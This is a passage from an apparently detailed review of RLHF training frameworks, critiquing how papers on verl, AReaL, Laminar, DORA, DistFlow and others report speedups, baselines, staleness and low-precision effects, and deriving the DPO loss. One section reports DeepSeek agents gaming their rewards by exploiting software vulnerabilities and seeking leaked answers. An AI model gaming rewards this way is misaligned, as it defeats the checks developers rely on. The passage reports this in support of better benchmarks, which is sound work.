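| RLHFSpec | verl at a named commit, OpenRLHF with no version | RLHFSpec's team | Chats and school maths, answers up to 2K tokens, 8 GPUs | Throughput, in charts | None given | None |

The last column shows a clear improvement over the papers of 2023 and 2024. Five of the six teams checked whether the faster system still trained the actor properly. The RLHFSpec team instead relied on earlier proofs that speculative decoding doesn't change the probabilities of the answers. That argument is reasonable if the code is correct, but a short training run would have tested the code too. None of the teams measured harmful responses.

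The answers about variation between runs are the weakest. In a checklist attached to their paper, Lu and Luo wrote that throughput is "a deterministic system throughput measurement" and needs no error bars. Their own results suggest otherwise. The synchronous and asynchronous versions of their system make identical updates in theory, but over 100 steps with the same 8-billion-parameter model, the asynchronous version trained on 918 million tokens and the synchronous one on 827 million. The actor's responses are partly random, so the amount of work differs from run to run.

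The test scores also need error bars. Lu and Luo wrote that their system's accuracy was within 1% of competing methods in all settings. But in their tables, their asynchronous system scores 3.3 points higher than MindSpeed-RL in one test and 2.5 points lower than their own synchronous version in another. The second test used 30 competition problems with eight answers each, so 2.5 points is six answers out of 240. The two versions may well be equally good, but the test is too small to show that they agree within 1%.

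### What "faster than verl" means

The Laminar and Relax papers both use verl as a baseline, but the teams tested different versions of it in different modes, which makes their results harder to compare. Sheng and colleagues compared Laminar with verl's synchronous mode, in which generation and training take turns on the same GPUs. Zhang and colleagues compared Relax with a verl setup that generated and trained at the same time on separate machines, which is a harder test for an asynchronous system.

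Relax's measured speedup depends on the baseline. With a 4-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, Relax took 125.6 seconds per step and verl took 150.5, a speedup of 1.20. In a separate test, Relax's asynchronous mode took 128.6 seconds and its own shared-GPU mode took 225.9, a speedup of 1.76. The faster system took almost the same time in both tests, so nearly all of the difference in speedup comes from the baseline.

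In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe the 1.20x comparison as on-policy, meaning that the actor trained only on its own current answers. Their experiments section describes it as off-policy, with answers up to one version old. The timings support the experiments section, because Relax's on-policy mode took 201.0 seconds per step, a third longer than verl took in the comparison. A developer who trains only on current answers therefore shouldn't expect the 1.20x speedup.

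Lu and Luo gave the most useful account of versions, listing the commit and date of each baseline. Their copies of verl date from December 2025 and January 2026. Wang and colleagues gave no verl version for DistFlow, but their 2026 paper lists version 0.8.5 of the vLLM generation engine. That is older than the 0.9.0 that Laminar's team used in 2025, so their copy of verl was probably not recent. This could matter a great deal for some of their results, because DistFlow was 1.09 to 1.64 times faster than verl with PPO, and one verl release in 2025 was about 1.4 times faster than earlier ones.

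Wang and colleagues also reported that verl ran out of memory with a 72-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, while DistFlow finished. A different setting might have prevented the failure, as in the dispute between Databricks and Snowflake. Readers would need to know verl's version and memory settings to find out.

Using identical settings for every system doesn't guarantee a fair test either. Lu and Luo trained all systems with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. AReaL, an asynchronous framework, reached 68.1% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 78.2% for verl. Lu and Luo suggested that older answers might have caused the gap. But the Laminar paper tested AReaL with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, based on the original AReaL paper. Lu and Luo's rate was a twentieth of that, which may explain part of AReaL's lower score.

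### "Up to" figures and averages

Each team reported at least one speedup much larger than most developers could expect to get. The table lists each paper's largest speedup beside a more modest one.

| System | Largest speedup | What it compares | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 8.2 | Generation time not overlapped with training, against a synchronous design | 1.11 to 1.17 times the throughput of the strongest rebuilt rival |
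| Laminar | 5.48 | Throughput, against verl | 2.56 on average over verl, 1.39 over AReaL |
| Periodic Asynchrony | 5.05 | Throughput per device, against MindSpeed-RL | 1.24 to 3.09 over verl |
| RLHFSpec | 3.01 | Whole iteration, against OpenRLHF | 1.42 to 1.47 on average over verl |
| DistFlow | 2.63 | Throughput with GRPO, against verl | 1.27 for a complete run |
| Relax | 2.00 | Step time, against its own shared-GPU mode | 1.20 over verl |

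DORA's figure of 8.2 is the easiest to misread. It describes only the time in each step that training spent waiting for generation. On 64 GPUs, this wait fell from 14.9 minutes to 1.8 because most generation now happened in the background, during training. The whole step became only 1.56 times faster. DORA reports both numbers, but its abstract gives the 8.2 alongside a throughput gain of up to 2.12 times. This resembles the old supercomputing habit of quoting the speed of an inner kernel instead of the whole program.

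Laminar's largest gains depend on cluster size. Sheng and colleagues kept the batch at 8,192 answers on every cluster. That is 512 answers per GPU on 16 GPUs but only eight on 1,024, so as GPUs are added, a synchronous system soon has too little work for each GPU. Laminar's average speedup over all its baselines was 1.41 on clusters of up to 64 GPUs and 3.34 on the largest clusters. Keeping the batch fixed is defensible because a larger batch can change how the actor learns, but a developer with 64 GPUs should expect a speedup near 1.41.

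Sheng and colleagues also measured how quickly the actor's reward rose. With Laminar, it rose 1.77 times faster than with the best competitor for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.59 times faster for a 32-billion-parameter one. That competitor was synchronous verl, although AReaL had higher throughput. The throughput and learning speedups aren't directly comparable because the team changed several settings between the tests. For example, it put no limit on the age of AReaL's answers when it measured throughput but limited them to four versions old when it measured learning.

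Lu and Luo's 5.05 is a ratio of tokens per second per device, and their system used 48 Ascend processors while MindSpeed-RL used 64. For the whole cluster, the ratio is

(33.449 × 48) ÷ (6.627 × 64) ≈ 3.8

Throughput per device is a sensible measure of cost, but adding devices usually lowers it. In Lu and Luo's own scaling test, it fell by 13% when the number of processors rose from 16 to 64. Running both systems on the same number of processors would have kept this effect out of the comparison.

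DistFlow reports a larger speedup for a single training step than for a full run. In one GRPO step on 32 GPUs, verl took 192.3 seconds and DistFlow took 91.9, a speedup of 2.09. Computing took about 80 seconds in both systems, so nearly all of the difference came from moving data and other overhead. The test used school maths problems with a length setting of 8,192 tokens, far more than most such answers need. If the software padded short answers to that length, as Wang and colleagues did in DistFlow's main tests, verl spent much of its time moving padding. In a full 20-epoch run with other maths problems and a 32-billion-parameter model, DistFlow took 21% less time, a speedup of 1.27.

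RLHFSpec's iterations were up to 3.01 times faster than OpenRLHF's on chat data, but speculative decoding can't account for all of that speedup, because the generation stage was at most 2.52 times faster. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to OpenRLHF's training stage, where they had to use smaller batches because OpenRLHF could not move model weights out of GPU memory. RLHFSpec is built on verl, so its average speedups over verl, 1.47 times on chats and 1.42 times on maths, are better estimates of what its design adds.

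### Throughput against total time

Lu and Luo printed both the throughput and the total number of training tokens, so readers can estimate how long each run took:

total time = training tokens ÷ (tokens per second per device × number of devices)

In the 100-step test with the 8-billion-parameter model, verl trained on 812 million tokens at 155.5 tokens per second on each of 16 processors, which works out to about 91 hours. Lu and Luo's system trained on 918 million tokens at 192.3 tokens per second on each processor, or about 83 hours. The next table repeats this calculation for their other comparisons with verl. The calculation for the smallest model is based on the assumption that both systems ran the same number of steps.

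| Test | Speedup in throughput | Speedup in total time |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, harder maths | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| 32B model, harder maths | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 7B model, school maths | 2.62 | 3.62 |
| 1.5B model, school maths | 3.09 | 4.25 |

Throughput exaggerated the system's advantage in the first two tests because its actor happened to write longer answers. It understated the advantage in the last two because Lu and Luo's software processes a prompt shared by several answers once instead of once per answer. This reduces the work but also the number of tokens counted, so the throughput figure doesn't reflect the saving. The right-hand column is more useful to a developer who wants to finish sooner.

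### When leaving out a rival is justified

In the Laminar paper, Sheng and colleagues left out StreamRL and LlamaRL because their code was not public, and AsyncFlow because it ran only on Ascend processors. Both reasons are sound, since a team can't time software it can't run. They also did more than they had to by building two common asynchronous designs on top of verl and timing those. These versions may lack the tuning of the original systems, but they give readers a rough idea of how the designs perform.

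The Laminar paper left out a third group of systems, which it considered poorly optimised. This omission does little harm, because beating slow systems would only have made Laminar look better. Wang and colleagues likewise excluded OpenRLHF, DeepSpeed and NeMo-Aligner from their DistFlow comparison, on the grounds that they were slower than verl. For OpenRLHF this reasoning was out of date, because its developers had reported in 2025 that it was faster than verl.

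DistFlow also excluded asynchronous systems such as AReaL and StreamRL, arguing that training on older answers "inevitably compromises model convergence and algorithmic correctness". Comparing synchronous systems separately is reasonable, because DistFlow is meant to make the same updates as verl and some developers want that. But how much older answers harm learning has to be measured, and Laminar, DORA and Relax all reported little or no harm when they limited the answers' age, though their developers also have an interest in the result. Training AReaL and DistFlow to the same test score and comparing the times would have addressed the question better than excluding AReaL.

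A paper that leaves frameworks out of its comparison should also narrow its claim. Wang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that DistFlow was up to 2.63 times faster than "state-of-the-art (SOTA) frameworks", but they had compared it only with verl. Their conclusion limits the claim to frameworks that generate and train on the same GPUs. Under Bailey's guideline, the abstract should have included that limit.

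Hu and colleagues compared DORA with three rival designs that they rebuilt in their company's own framework, and excluded all outside systems. This isolates the effect of the new idea, because the rest of the code is the same, but it doesn't show whether DORA is faster than verl or AReaL. The team lists that comparison as future work. In the largest test, on 4,096 processors, they compared DORA only with the synchronous system they had been using in production, because running all the baselines at that scale would have cost too much.

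### Which methods and rewards the papers time

Speed figures can steer developers toward a method only if somebody has published figures for it. The count for these six papers is lopsided:

| Reward in the timed comparisons | Papers |
|---|---|
| Verifiable reward, stated or apparent | 5 |
| Learned reward model, stated | 0 |
| Safety reward or cost model | 0 |
| Not stated | 1 |

The five papers with verifiable rewards all timed GRPO or its variant DAPO on maths problems. Hu and colleagues refer to a "binary reward model" in DORA's tests, but it gave only +1 or −1 on problems with known answers, so it was probably a simple answer check. DistFlow also timed PPO, with a critic as large as the actor, but replaced the reward model with a function, which removed one of the four models in ordinary PPO-based RLHF.

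RLHFSpec is the only paper in the group for which the kind of training tested is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe RLHF with all four models but don't name the algorithm or the reward model used in their experiments. Half of their tests used real conversations, which have no answer key, so a learned reward model seems likely. If so, RLHFSpec's figures are the only ones in the group for the kind of training that InstructGPT made standard.

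By contrast, the framework papers of 2023 and 2024 include timings for PPO, and verl's developers also timed Safe RLHF. These six papers contain several speed figures for GRPO on maths problems, but none for Safe RLHF on current software.

Teams may have good reasons for this choice. Many of their users train reasoning models, and public maths datasets come with answers. Leaving out the reward model also removes a component that each framework might configure differently. A missing figure does not mean that a method is slow. For example, Sheng and colleagues expect Laminar's gains to carry over to PPO, but they did not test this.

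Relax's timings hint at how much time extra models might add to training. In verl, the reference model's calculations added 27.3 seconds to each step. Relax ran the reference model on separate GPUs at the same time as training, so it added nothing to the step time. A framework might avoid the added time from a reward or cost model in the same way, although that model would still occupy GPUs.

### Comparisons between rivals

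None of the six teams is neutral, but a paper that tests two rival systems also compares them with each other. A team has less reason to favour one rival over the other than to favour its own system, so the comparison between rivals deserves more trust. It still deserves less trust than a test by a team with no framework to promote, such as the content-moderation researchers who compared TRL with verl for their own use.

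Lu and Luo's test on eight A100 GPUs is the best example of an independent comparison, because they built neither verl nor AReaL. In their test, AReaL had 2.2 times verl's throughput. Laminar's averages imply a similar ratio of about 1.8 (2.56 ÷ 1.39), though its team had built verl. Both teams also found that training with verl produced better or faster learning despite its lower throughput. This agreement is encouraging because the teams used different hardware, models and versions.

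RLHFSpec's results imply that verl was about twice as fast as OpenRLHF over a whole iteration (3.01 ÷ 1.50) but only 1.17 times as fast in generation (2.52 ÷ 2.16). This is weaker evidence because the RLHFSpec team knew verl's code well from building on it, and because the result depended on OpenRLHF's smaller training batches. OpenRLHF's developers had found their own system faster on eight H200s, which have much more memory.

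### Shared code and the chance to reply

Builders can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that others can check their work. The code for DistFlow and Relax is public, and Lu and Luo promise to release their code too, so verl's developers can rerun some of these comparisons and publish a reply. Laminar's team also includes seven of the verl paper's authors, so it is hard to argue that they didn't know how to configure verl.

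This protects readers less when a rerun costs more. Repeating all 195 steps of Relax's comparison with verl would take about 240 GPU-hours, and 20 steps would take about 25, which many university groups could afford. Hardly anyone outside a large company can repeat Laminar's test on 1,024 GPUs or DORA's on 4,096 processors, and some of the largest gains reported for asynchronous systems are at those scales. A rival with the hardware still needs the baseline's version and settings, which take very little effort to publish.

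## Asynchronous and low-precision training: speed that changes what is learned

Asynchronous training and low-precision generation speed up training, but they also change the updates the actor receives. Faster weight transfer and more efficient placement of models on GPUs should deliver the same updates sooner. In asynchronous training, the actor learns from answers that an older version of it wrote. In low-precision generation, a slightly distorted copy of the actor writes the answers. Developers still describe such runs as PPO or GRPO, so a speed figure can lead them to a different training procedure under the same name.

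### Generating and training at the same time

A synchronous system can't update the actor until the slowest answer in the batch is finished. The slides for *AReaL*, an asynchronous framework from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, give the example of a batch in which most answers take ten minutes and one takes two hours. If eight GPUs each generated one of these answers, seven would sit idle for 110 minutes each, wasting 80% of the total GPU time.

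An asynchronous system gives generation and training separate GPUs. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe the following steps:

1. Three quarters of the GPUs generate answers without a break. When one answer ends, another starts.
2. A separate service scores each finished answer, for example by running unit tests, and stores it in a buffer.
3. As soon as the buffer holds a full batch, the remaining GPUs update the actor.
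4. The generating GPUs interrupt their unfinished answers, load the new weights, recompute the KV cache and continue from the same token.

A slow answer no longer holds up the others, but the actor may be updated several times between the start of an answer and its use in training. The number of those updates is the answer's staleness. Because of the interruptions, a long answer can contain passages generated by several versions of the actor.

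AReaL limits staleness by refusing to start new answers too far ahead of training:

(answers started − 1) ÷ batch size, rounded down ≤ updates so far + maximum staleness

With 1,000 answers per batch, 10 updates so far and a maximum staleness of 4, the system may start answers up to number 15,000. The actor will not train on the last thousand until it has had 14 updates, four more than when the system started them. A maximum staleness of 0 makes the system synchronous again.

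### How one answer can dominate an update

The mathematics behind PPO and GRPO assumes that the current actor wrote the answers, although, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, recent work with language models nearly always departs from this slightly. The standard correction is to weight each answer by an importance ratio:

importance ratio = current actor's probability of the answer ÷ probability under the actor that wrote it

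If the old actor would write a given answer 1% of the time and the current one 2%, the ratio is 2, so the answer counts double.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences per token compound. Suppose the current actor makes each token of a 3,000-token answer 0.1% more probable than the old actor did. The ratio of the whole answer's new probability to its old one is then 1.001³⁰⁰⁰, or about 20. If the other seven answers in a batch of eight have a ratio of 1, this one carries 20/27 of the total weight, or 74%. The direction of the update then depends mostly on whether that answer was right.

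Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the ratios)² ÷ sum of the squared ratios = 27² ÷ 407 ≈ 1.8

The batch of eight is therefore about as informative as a batch of two. Truncated importance sampling prevents this by capping the ratio. With a cap of 2, the long answer has 22% of the weight and the effective sample size rises to 7.4, but the update is biased because the answer should have counted 20 times rather than twice. Many systems instead compute a separate ratio for each token, which keeps the ratios small but corrects only approximately for the change in the actor.

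### AReaL's 2.77x and its accuracy checks

PPO needs a second change to handle old answers. It normally limits how far the actor can move from the version that generated the answer. If that version is several updates old, the limit pulls the actor back toward a worse model. AReaL instead limits how far the actor can move from its state just before the current update, and uses a per-token importance ratio to correct for the age of the answers.

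Fu and colleagues advertised a speedup of up to 2.77x over synchronous systems. They trained each model for the same number of steps with and without asynchrony, then compared scores on competition maths (for the two smaller models) or programming (for the two larger ones):

| Model | Synchronous AReaL, hours | verl, hours (estimated) | AReaL, hours | Speedup over synchronous AReaL | Speedup over verl | Score, synchronous and asynchronous AReaL |
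|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 41.0 | 33.6 | 14.8 | 2.77 | 2.27 | 42.0, 42.2 |
| 7B | 57.7 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 2.27 | 2.05 | 63.0, 63.1 |
| 14B | 48.8 | 44.4 | 21.9 | 2.23 | 2.03 | 56.7, 58.1 |
| 32B | 51.1 | 46.4 | 31.1 | 1.64 | 1.49 | 61.2, 61.0 |

The 2.77 figure is relative to AReaL's own synchronous mode, which was slower than verl in all four cases. For a developer who already uses verl, the relevant speedups are in the sixth column and range from 1.49 to 2.27. These are estimates, because the team measured verl's throughput and calculated the hours from it.

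The scores are the more valuable part of the table because they show that the faster runs produced models of about the same quality. Fu and colleagues also varied the maximum staleness for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with and without the changed PPO objective. The scores below are for the 2024 problems of AIME, an American maths competition, on which the model scored 29.3 before training.

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | AReaL's objective |
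|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Training with ordinary PPO and a staleness of up to 4 left the model worse than before, though the run's throughput would have looked excellent. AReaL's objective prevented most of the damage up to a staleness of 8, the limit the team used for maths, but not beyond it. These results weaken the DistFlow team's argument that older answers inevitably harm learning, which the team gave as a reason for excluding asynchronous rivals from its tests.

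However, each score comes from a single run, and Fu and colleagues left out error bars because large runs are expensive. The odd result at a staleness of 4, far worse than with no limit, suggests that chance strongly affects the scores, so a one-point difference in this table means little.

### Variance-controlled updates

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, investigated why asynchronous training sometimes collapses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using answers up to ten updates old and capping each answer's importance ratio at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest in their earlier tests. The effective sample size fell first. The current model then diverged sharply from the one generating the answers, and reward and test accuracy dropped. The same sequence appeared with other models and tasks, which supports their diagnosis that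 a few heavily weighted answers were dominating the updates.

Their remedy, VCPO, reduces the learning rate (the size of each update) when the batch is less informative:

new learning rate = usual learning rate × √(effective sample size as a share of the batch ÷ the same share in synchronous training)

In the example with eight answers, the share is 1.8/8, or 22%. If synchronous training had a share of 100%, the learning rate would fall to 47% of its usual value. VCPO also changes the average reward that it subtracts from each answer's reward, so that answers with large ratios and large effects on the weights count more in the average. This change lengthened each step by 19% in a timing test.

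Huang and colleagues reported that VCPO "matches synchronous performance" with a 2.5x speedup. They measured this on three tests with checkable answers:

| Test | Maximum lag in updates | Synchronous score | VCPO score | Synchronous GPU-hours | VCPO GPU-hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 | 1.60 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 | 1.45 |
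| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 | 2.49 |

The 2.5x speedup comes from the test with the longest answers and the least staleness. The asynchronous run needed 220 steps and the synchronous run 300, so a factor of 1.36 came from needing fewer steps and a factor of 1.82 from faster steps. Counting both is a legitimate way to measure time to quality, but the number of steps needed to reach a given score varies by chance, especially on AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other two tests, both systems ran for 400 steps and the speedup was about 1.5x.

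VCPO stayed stable even with answers 128 updates old, which is reassuring about its robustness. But tolerating such a long lag has little practical use, because Huang and colleagues found no further speedup beyond a lag of ten updates.

### DeepSeek's production system

Asynchronous training is now used well beyond research prototypes. In its report on the model V4.1-Flash, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) wrote that it now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks. Unlike AReaL, its system runs generation and training on the same GPUs. Generation runs until enough answers are ready, then stops at the next token while the actor trains.

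DeepSeek reports that the actor may learn to write answers that are too short, because short answers finish first and fill the early batches. Throughput measurements don't capture this side effect. DeepSeek discards some of the early short answers and limits how many prompts from each dataset are in progress at once. It also caps the proportion of old answers and ignores tokens that are too stale. An earlier version of its system started whole batches ahead of time, which made the training metrics swing violently.

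When an answer resumes after an update, DeepSeek reuses the KV cache that the older actor computed, whereas AReaL recomputes it. Reusing the cache saves time, but the new actor then continues from the old one's intermediate results. DeepSeek reports that generation became much more efficient, but gives no speedup figure or comparison with a synchronously trained model. Its use of the technique shows that a leading developer considers the side effects manageable, but outsiders can't tell how large they are.

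### Two engines with the same weights

Even a synchronous system may, in effect, train on answers from a different actor, because frameworks such as verl generate answers with an engine like vLLM and train with other software such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that when the two programs used the same weights, one gave some tokens a probability of 1 and the other gave those tokens a probability of 0.

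The cause is rounding. BF16, the 16-bit number format usually used for training, stores only seven binary digits after the leading one, so the numbers it can represent just above 1 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 and then adds 0.003 again, each result rounds back down to 1. If it adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. GPUs keep extra digits within a single sum, so real cases are less simple, but two engines that divide the work differently still round differently. Because each token depends on those before it, the errors build up.

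Truncated importance sampling can also correct for a mismatch between the training software and the generation engine. The ratio is then the training software's probability of a token divided by the generation engine's. verl's documentation describes one framework of corrections for both old answers and mismatched engines.

How much the mismatch between the rollout and training engines matters depends on the task. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, a lecture by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), showed that it destabilised a 32-billion-parameter model on hard maths but was possibly negligible on school maths. The largest gaps grew with answer length and with differences in how the two engines divided the model among GPUs. The correction neither helped nor hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model with small gaps.

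### FP16 against BF16

FP16 also uses 16 bits but gives ten of them to the digits, so its numbers just above 1 are only 0.001 apart. In the example above, both orders of addition give the same result. But FP16 has a smaller range, which is why developers had moved to BF16. It can't represent numbers above about 65,000, and it rounds very small ones to zero.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a test that a sound training procedure should pass. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in a maths dataset 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, training should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%.

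| Procedure | Peak accuracy on the training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO without correction | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| BF16, capped ratio for each token | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| BF16, ratio for each answer, extreme answers discarded | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16, simple policy gradient | 99% | Stable |

Accuracies were higher with Oat, another training framework, which suggests that the choice of software affects learning as well as speed. The ranking also held on problems outside the training set, with the FP16 model scoring 39% on AIME 2024 and the stable BF16 model 34%.

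The fixes slowed training by different amounts. Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra pass needed to calculate the BF16 corrections takes up about a quarter of the training computation. Generating in 32-bit precision also made BF16 training stable, but it was nearly three times slower. Using FP16 did not reduce speed. FP16 and uncorrected BF16 would therefore score the same on a benchmark of throughput alone, even though the FP16 run reached 99% and the uncorrected BF16 run collapsed.

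Qi and colleagues found the same advantage with larger models, including one with 14 billion parameters. They concede that FP16's limited range might cause trouble in very large models. FP16 also does not solve the problem of old answers. In Huang and colleagues' test with a lag of 12 updates, it delayed but did not prevent the collapse, as expected if most of the difference there came from staleness rather than rounding.

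### Generating answers in 8 bits

FP8 takes half the memory of BF16 and can in principle double the speed of generation, but it is much less precise. In the common version, the values it can represent just above 1 are 0.125 apart before scaling.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) released FlashRL, which generates in 8 bits while training in BF16. Without correction, models trained this way scored significantly worse than models trained with BF16 generation. When corrected with truncated importance sampling, they matched BF16 runs that used the same correction and beat BF16 runs that didn't. The correction improves BF16 training too, so the comparison depends on which baseline is used.

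A later NVIDIA test is less careful on this point. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in verl with answers of up to 20,000 tokens. With the correction, FP8 generation gave about the same accuracy as BF16, and without it the accuracy dropped noticeably. But the BF16 run had no correction, so the comparison may understate the accuracy lost by using FP8. They also tested a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (which uses only part of its weights for each token), this time with the correction in both runs, and the accuracy again matched.

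FP8 made generation 10 to 20% faster for the smaller model and 30 to 50% faster for the larger one. If generation takes 80% of each iteration, the smaller model's training speeds up by only 8 to 15% overall. That gain disappears if the actor needs 15% more updates because of the lower precision.

*Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with FP8 generation and BF16 training. Accuracy kept pace with full BF16 training when answers were limited to 4,000 tokens, but fell behind at 8,000 and collapsed after only 20 steps at 16,000. Difficulty also mattered, as a model that had already learned to reason did well on school maths, while an untuned base model fell behind on harder problems. The setup Xi and colleagues criticise seems to have lacked the importance correction, which probably explains much of the difference from NVIDIA's results at 20,000 tokens.

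Their own system uses FP8 for both generation and the corresponding calculations in training, so that the two engines make the same rounding errors. This reduced the typical accuracy loss from more than 5% to about 1%. Generation became up to 1.33 times faster, but a complete iteration became at most 1.16 times faster. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also reports that using FP8 throughout narrows the gap between the engines.

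Rounding can also make the answers stale in a synchronous system. Each update changes the weights very slightly, and *QuRL* (2026) reports that 8-bit rounding erases most of these changes, so the copy that generates answers barely changes as the actor trains. *QuRL* rescales the weights so that updates are large enough to change the rounded values. Its 8-bit generation had 20 to 80% higher throughput.

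Bailey wanted authors to explain why lower precision was sufficient when they used it. In reinforcement learning, an explanation based on short answers and easy problems doesn't apply to long answers and hard problems.

### Twice the throughput and a later finish

Time to quality depends on the number of updates as well as on how long each one takes. Suppose a synchronous system reaches a target score after 400 updates of 180 seconds each, or 20 hours. An asynchronous system has twice the throughput, so an update takes 90 seconds. Its stale answers reduce the effective sample size, and it lowers the learning rate by Huang and colleagues' rule. If progress per update is proportional to the learning rate, which is a simplification, the results are as follows:

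| Effective sample size, compared with synchronous training | Learning rate | Updates needed | Hours to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 400 | 10 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 800 | 20 |
| 16% | 0.4 | 1,000 | 25 |

At 16%, the system with twice the throughput finishes five hours later. Without the lower learning rate, it might finish sooner, or training might collapse and never reach the target.

Huang and colleagues' runs needed no more updates than synchronous training, so they did much better than the lower rows. But the Laminar team saw something like the last row when it compared rival systems. AReaL had higher throughput than synchronous verl, yet the reward rose faster with verl.

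A short timing test can't distinguish these cases. The verl team's test ran for 15 iterations in total, and a test of that length would have ended before Xi and colleagues' FP8 run collapsed at step 20. One of Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs collapsed only after about 600 steps.

### MLPerf's remedy

MLPerf Training deals with this problem by timing complete runs to a fixed score, with the data and the model specified in advance. Because training involves chance, the original rules required five or ten runs, depending on the task, and averaged the times after dropping the fastest and slowest. Later rules added a convergence check, which compares how much data a submission and the reference implementation need to reach the target score. A submission that needs too little data fails the check, since it may have changed the learning problem instead of running it faster.

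MLPerf added a reinforcement learning test in its November 2026 round, so it now covers the kind of training discussed here. Testers would also have to run every framework on the same hardware to rank the frameworks rather than the chips.

The compute needed for repeated runs is the main obstacle for smaller teams. In Huang and colleagues' AIME test, one synchronous run and one asynchronous run took 589 GPU-hours together, so five of each would take about 2,900. A team could reasonably use a smaller model for the repeated runs and confirm the result with one large run, although problems that appear only in large models might then show up once or not at all.

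The choice of target accuracy can also change the ranking. In Qi and colleagues' test, all four procedures passed 70% at some point, including the two that later collapsed, but only two reached 95%. A useful rule would require the model to stay above the target for several evaluations in a row.

### A quality target for alignment

For maths, the target can be a score on problems that the actor never saw in training. A target for alignment is harder to choose. The reward model's score is the most convenient, but it would favour the wrong systems, because a team could reach a given score sooner by weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference model, or by removing that model, which would also raise throughput. Either change would leave the actor freer to find answers that the reward model overrates.

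Verifiable rewards have the same weakness when the check has a loophole. DeepSeek frequently saw its agents try to game their rewards during training. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some tried to obtain leaked answers from servers that supply software packages. If training systems were compared by how quickly they reach a fixed reward, one whose agents found such a loophole early would rank first.

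A better target would combine at least two measurements not used in training. One is the rate of harmful responses to a hidden set of prompts, judged by people or by a classifier the developers did not train against. The other is usefulness, measured for example by how often independent judges prefer the model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. The organisers would have to replace the prompts regularly, or developers would tune for them, as database vendors did for the 17 queries of TPC-D.

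The prompt set would also have to be large. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of all possible prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts will typically measure a rate between about 1.1% and 2.9%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to 1.7% to 2.3%.

The accuracy checks reported for AReaL, VCPO and the FP16 and FP8 systems don't resemble this, because they cover maths, programming and puzzles, where a program can verify the answer. Staleness and rounding might matter less in safety training, where shorter answers are common, or they might matter more, because a learned reward model gives the actor more room to exploit errors. A test with the combined target could show which is true, and could also compare PPO with DPO, since its result doesn't depend on how many models or tokens a method uses.

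## DPO and GRPO: methods that need fewer models

DPO and GRPO both need fewer models than PPO, so they are the main test of the premise that alignment methods that need less compute are less safe. DPO does without the reward model, the critic and the answers generated during training, while GRPO does without only the critic. The evidence on safety differs between the two methods.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

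RLHF searches for the actor with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known solution to this problem. The best actor multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

best actor's probability = reference model's probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

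Z is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate Z, so developers can't use the formula directly. But rearranging it gives the link between reward and log-ratio that DPO relies on, with β × log Z as the term that depends only on the prompt:

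reward = β × log(best actor's probability ÷ reference model's probability) + β × log Z

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best actor then gives them probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. Without the Z term, the rearranged formula gives rewards of 0.28 and −0.72. Both are too low by 0.72, but the difference between them is still 1.

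Preference labels depend only on the difference in reward between two answers. Reward models usually assume that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), which is 73% for a difference of 1. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the rewards in this expression with the actor's log-ratios, and Z cancelled. The resulting DPO loss trains the actor to predict the labels in a preference dataset. When training starts, the actor and the reference model are identical, so the actor predicts 50% for every pair. Later, the pairs it still orders wrongly influence the update most.

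The DPO loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, if the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's drops by 90%, the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be unlabelled. Meta modified the loss for its Llama 3 models partly to stop preferred answers from losing probability.

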